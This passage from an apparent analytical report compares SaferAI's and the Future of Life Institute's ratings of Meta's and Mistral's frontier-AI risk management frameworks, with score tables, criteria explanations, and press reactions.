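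The card for Muse Glimmer contains no results for a maliciously fine-tuned version. This gap matters more for Muse Spark Open, a much larger model whose weights Meta released on 15 October. It is the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the preceding version, before safeguards, posed a high risk in either hacking or chemical and biological weapons.

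*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) said that Meta had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but did not mention malicious fine-tuning. The same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) advertised software for training the model further, which is also how a user would remove the refusals that Meta added.

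## SaferAI's ratings of Meta and Mistral

Since 2025, SaferAI has scored Meta only on what the company promises in its safety framework, so Meta's test results no longer affect its score. The latest version of SaferAI's paper gives Meta 21%, fourth of twelve companies and one point above Google DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch put Meta far below DeepMind. Mistral has no current score because it has not published a framework.

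### The first ratings

In October 2024 SaferAI graded six companies' risk management from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". Campos said xAI got 0 because it had barely published anything about risk management. Chow reported no number for Mistral and no specific reasons for its rating or Meta's. TIME later reported Meta's first score as 14%, which is 0.7 out of 5.

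SaferAI described its method in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. The method assessed how a company identified risks, how much risk the company was willing to accept, and how it planned to stay within that limit. Companies did worst on the second point. SaferAI argued that any company that sets a capability threshold accepts some level of risk, knowingly or not.

SaferAI illustrated the point with an argument between two people about one of Anthropic's safety levels. One thinks the level is too dangerous because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% and considers that risk acceptable. Testing the model cannot settle whether 5% is acceptable, so SaferAI wants companies to state such numbers openly so that others can challenge them.

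One reader replied that SaferAI was wrong to focus on how the leading companies behave. The reader thought open-source AI was also a substantial source of risk, and that a major danger from a company like Meta was how much it helped open-source developers catch up. The criteria did not measure this, so Meta could have improved its score by managing its own risks better while still speeding up other developers.

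### How SaferAI scores a framework

The 2025 method has 65 criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers finding possible dangers and working out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers risk tolerance and thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. SaferAI left governance out of the first edition because it influences everything else a company does, so scoring it separately might have counted the same strengths twice.

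A company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It scores 0% if its framework does not mention the subject and 25% if the framework covers it partially, with little detail. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, along with the passages they were based on.

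Every company scored poorly, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best mark on every criterion would still score only a little over 50%. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Meta's 21% is low by the standards of nuclear power but slightly above the median for AI companies with a framework.

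Meta scored 22% in the second edition, which came out in July 2025. SaferAI had changed both the criteria and the evidence since the first edition, and TIME reported that the more detailed method accounted for some of the differences in scores. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) presented Meta's score as an improvement from 14%, and Semafor incorrectly wrote that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in 2024. Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework between the two editions, so part of the rise was probably real, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two scores.

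The later drop in Meta's overall score from 22% to 21% seems to come from its risk analysis score. The paper's tables list that score as 27%, but one sentence still lists it as 30%, which would bring the overall score back to 22%.

### What earned Meta marks and what it lacked

| Group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Median of 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 26% | 16% |
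| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 41% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 21% | 20% | 34% | 18% |

Meta scored 41% for describing what could go wrong (risk modelling), more than any other company. Its framework lists catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams, and sets out scenarios that could lead to them. In the corporate break-in scenario, an AI system steals the target company's most valuable secrets for much less than criminals would charge.

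It also had the highest mark, 75%, for describing in words the outcomes it would not accept. But it got only 10% for expressing its risk tolerance as a likelihood and severity of harm, and no company did better.

Meta was much vaguer about safeguards. It scored 75% for saying how tightly it would restrict access to a model at each level of risk, but 10% for describing the security measures that would enforce those restrictions. It also scored 10% for its misuse safeguard targets, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining the term. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta committed to stress-testing these safeguards only for models it was not considering for external release. That is a serious gap for an open-weight developer, because its users can attack the safeguards for as long as they like.

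Meta clearly promised to stop development if it could not control a critical risk, which earned it 50%, the joint highest mark. But the promise covers only models that would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, so a dangerous model might not qualify if a rival had already released something similar. Meta's reports on CWM and Muse Glimmer relied on the same kind of comparison.

Governance was Meta's weakest area, at 15%. The whole industry was weak on independent checks. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

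Some of the criteria fit open release badly. For example, security against theft does little for weights that Meta intends to publish. Most of the poorly fitting criteria belong to risk treatment, but leaving out that whole group would raise Meta's score only to 22%, so the poor fit explains very little of its low score.

### Why SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Meta

AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for research and test results as well as plans, and DeepMind had much more research and testing to show. SaferAI graded only written commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta was more explicit than DeepMind about risk modelling and about monitoring models after release, while DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Campos told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored comparatively low because it made few solid commitments.

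The same difference in method could also help Meta. Stein-Perlman could mark Meta down for publishing no dangerous-capability results in the Llama 4 model card, but the omission did not affect Meta's rating under SaferAI's rules.

Meta's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. Meta averaged 21.25% across the four groups and DeepMind 20.25%, from totals of 85 and 81. The gap comes entirely from governance, where both did badly, because their marks in the other three groups total 70 each.

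A single criterion could also account for the whole gap. Meta got 75% for describing unacceptable outcomes in words, and DeepMind got 10%. If that criterion had the average weight, one sixty-fifth of the total, the 65-point difference would be worth one point overall. SaferAI weights its criteria unequally, so the effect may be larger or smaller. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion, and a few such disagreements could reverse the order.

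The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a rough check on SaferAI's ratings. Its section on safety frameworks used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but the institute's own reviewers did the grading. They gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so different graders may not be the only reason for the change.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of SaferAI's method, which is that it records whether a company has made a commitment but cannot show whether the commitment is good. A company can earn marks for a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) raised this problem with Meta's framework. It noted that only Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, but judged that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and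 left unclear who would make the decisions.

Companies may also do more or less than they write down. SaferAI responds that its criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a thin framework is itself a fault. That is reasonable if the purpose is to hold companies to account, but it means Meta's 21% measures the quality of its written framework and is only indirect evidence about the company's safety work.

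The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and DeepMind, after SaferAI had helped write its framework. Even with fair grading, a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria has a good idea of what to include. G42's third place may partly reflect how its framework was written, so it is only weak evidence that G42 manages risk better than Meta.

### Mistral's missing framework

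Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It still had no public framework on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the Paris summit's programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Mistral, which missed its deadline, therefore did not have to explain itself at a summit hosted by its own country.

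Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. It indicated in 2025 that it intended to comply with the EU's code of practice, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. Complying would require Mistral to give the AI Office a framework, but a document that only a regulator sees would not fulfil the promise Mistral made at Seoul.

Mistral is secretive about other subjects too. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI companies on disclosure, gave it a score of zero on whether it names its main public datasets and noted that the company makes clear it does not provide information about its training data. Mistral may therefore be addressing catastrophic risks without saying so, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

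Mistral avoided a second poor rating in 2025 because SaferAI changed its method and no longer rated the company, which had published no framework. Cohere, which had published a thin framework, came last with 8%.

### How companies and the press responded

Bengio endorsed the first ratings and argued for outside grading, writing, "We can't let them grade their own homework." Chow's article originally misdescribed SaferAI's work, and TIME corrected it the same day. SaferAI had assessed companies' red-teaming procedures but had not tried to break any models itself.

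DeepMind gave the most substantial reply to the second edition. A spokesperson told TIME that the new reports, from SaferAI and Future of Life Institute, "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". SaferAI's rating does leave some of those efforts out, by design. But the reply did not address Campos's criticism that DeepMind's commitments were weak, or that it had released Gemini 2.5 without safety information, which he called an "egregious failure".

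Neither Meta nor Mistral appears to have replied publicly to SaferAI. TIME quoted no response from Meta to either edition of the ratings, and none from Mistral to the only edition that graded it.

Most coverage focused on industry-wide failings. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) combined SaferAI's findings with those of the Future of Life Institute and stressed that even the best-prepared companies had worrying gaps.

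### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded both Meta and Mistral in its summer 2026 index, which covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Meta came fourth and Mistral last.

| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | C | D- | F |
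| Safety frameworks | C | C- | F |
| Existential safety | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | D- |
| Overall | C | D+ | F |

Meta rose two places from the previous index. It had tested its models more, offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws related to catastrophic risk, and published a more detailed framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026. It also rose partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

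The new framework has detailed sections on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It classifies each model's risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Meta must also describe how it plans to release each model, including whether the weights will be open.

The framework ties these levels to test results for two of its three hacking outcomes. A model that scores below a set threshold on simple challenges counts as "moderate or lower", and one that does better moves on to harder challenges. Meta discloses no such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so outsiders cannot check how it decided that Muse Spark was likely to be "high" risk in that area before safeguards.

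The reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but considered the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also said Meta had weakened its earlier promise to pause and had given its board no power over deployment decisions. Some of Meta's other low grades have little to do with catastrophic risk. The reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

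Mistral received an F in five of the six areas. The Future of Life Institute told it to publish a framework and a governance structure, and criticised its leaders for consistently playing down, and sometimes dismissing, the risks of advanced AI. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, though Meta did. The institute admits that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

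Mistral's grade is partly due to its models' poor results on safety benchmarks, which test how a model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. These results are the most direct evidence in the index that Mistral's safety work is weak as well as undocumented, although the benchmarks mostly concern everyday harms. One criterion in the same area of the index, whether a company stops users from disabling safeguards through further training, is poorly suited to open release.

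Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute chose the criteria and the reviewers, so a company that dismisses such risks was unlikely to do well. Meta's D+ also reflects a period when the company was not publishing weights. The reviewers received their evidence in June 2026, two months before Meta resumed.
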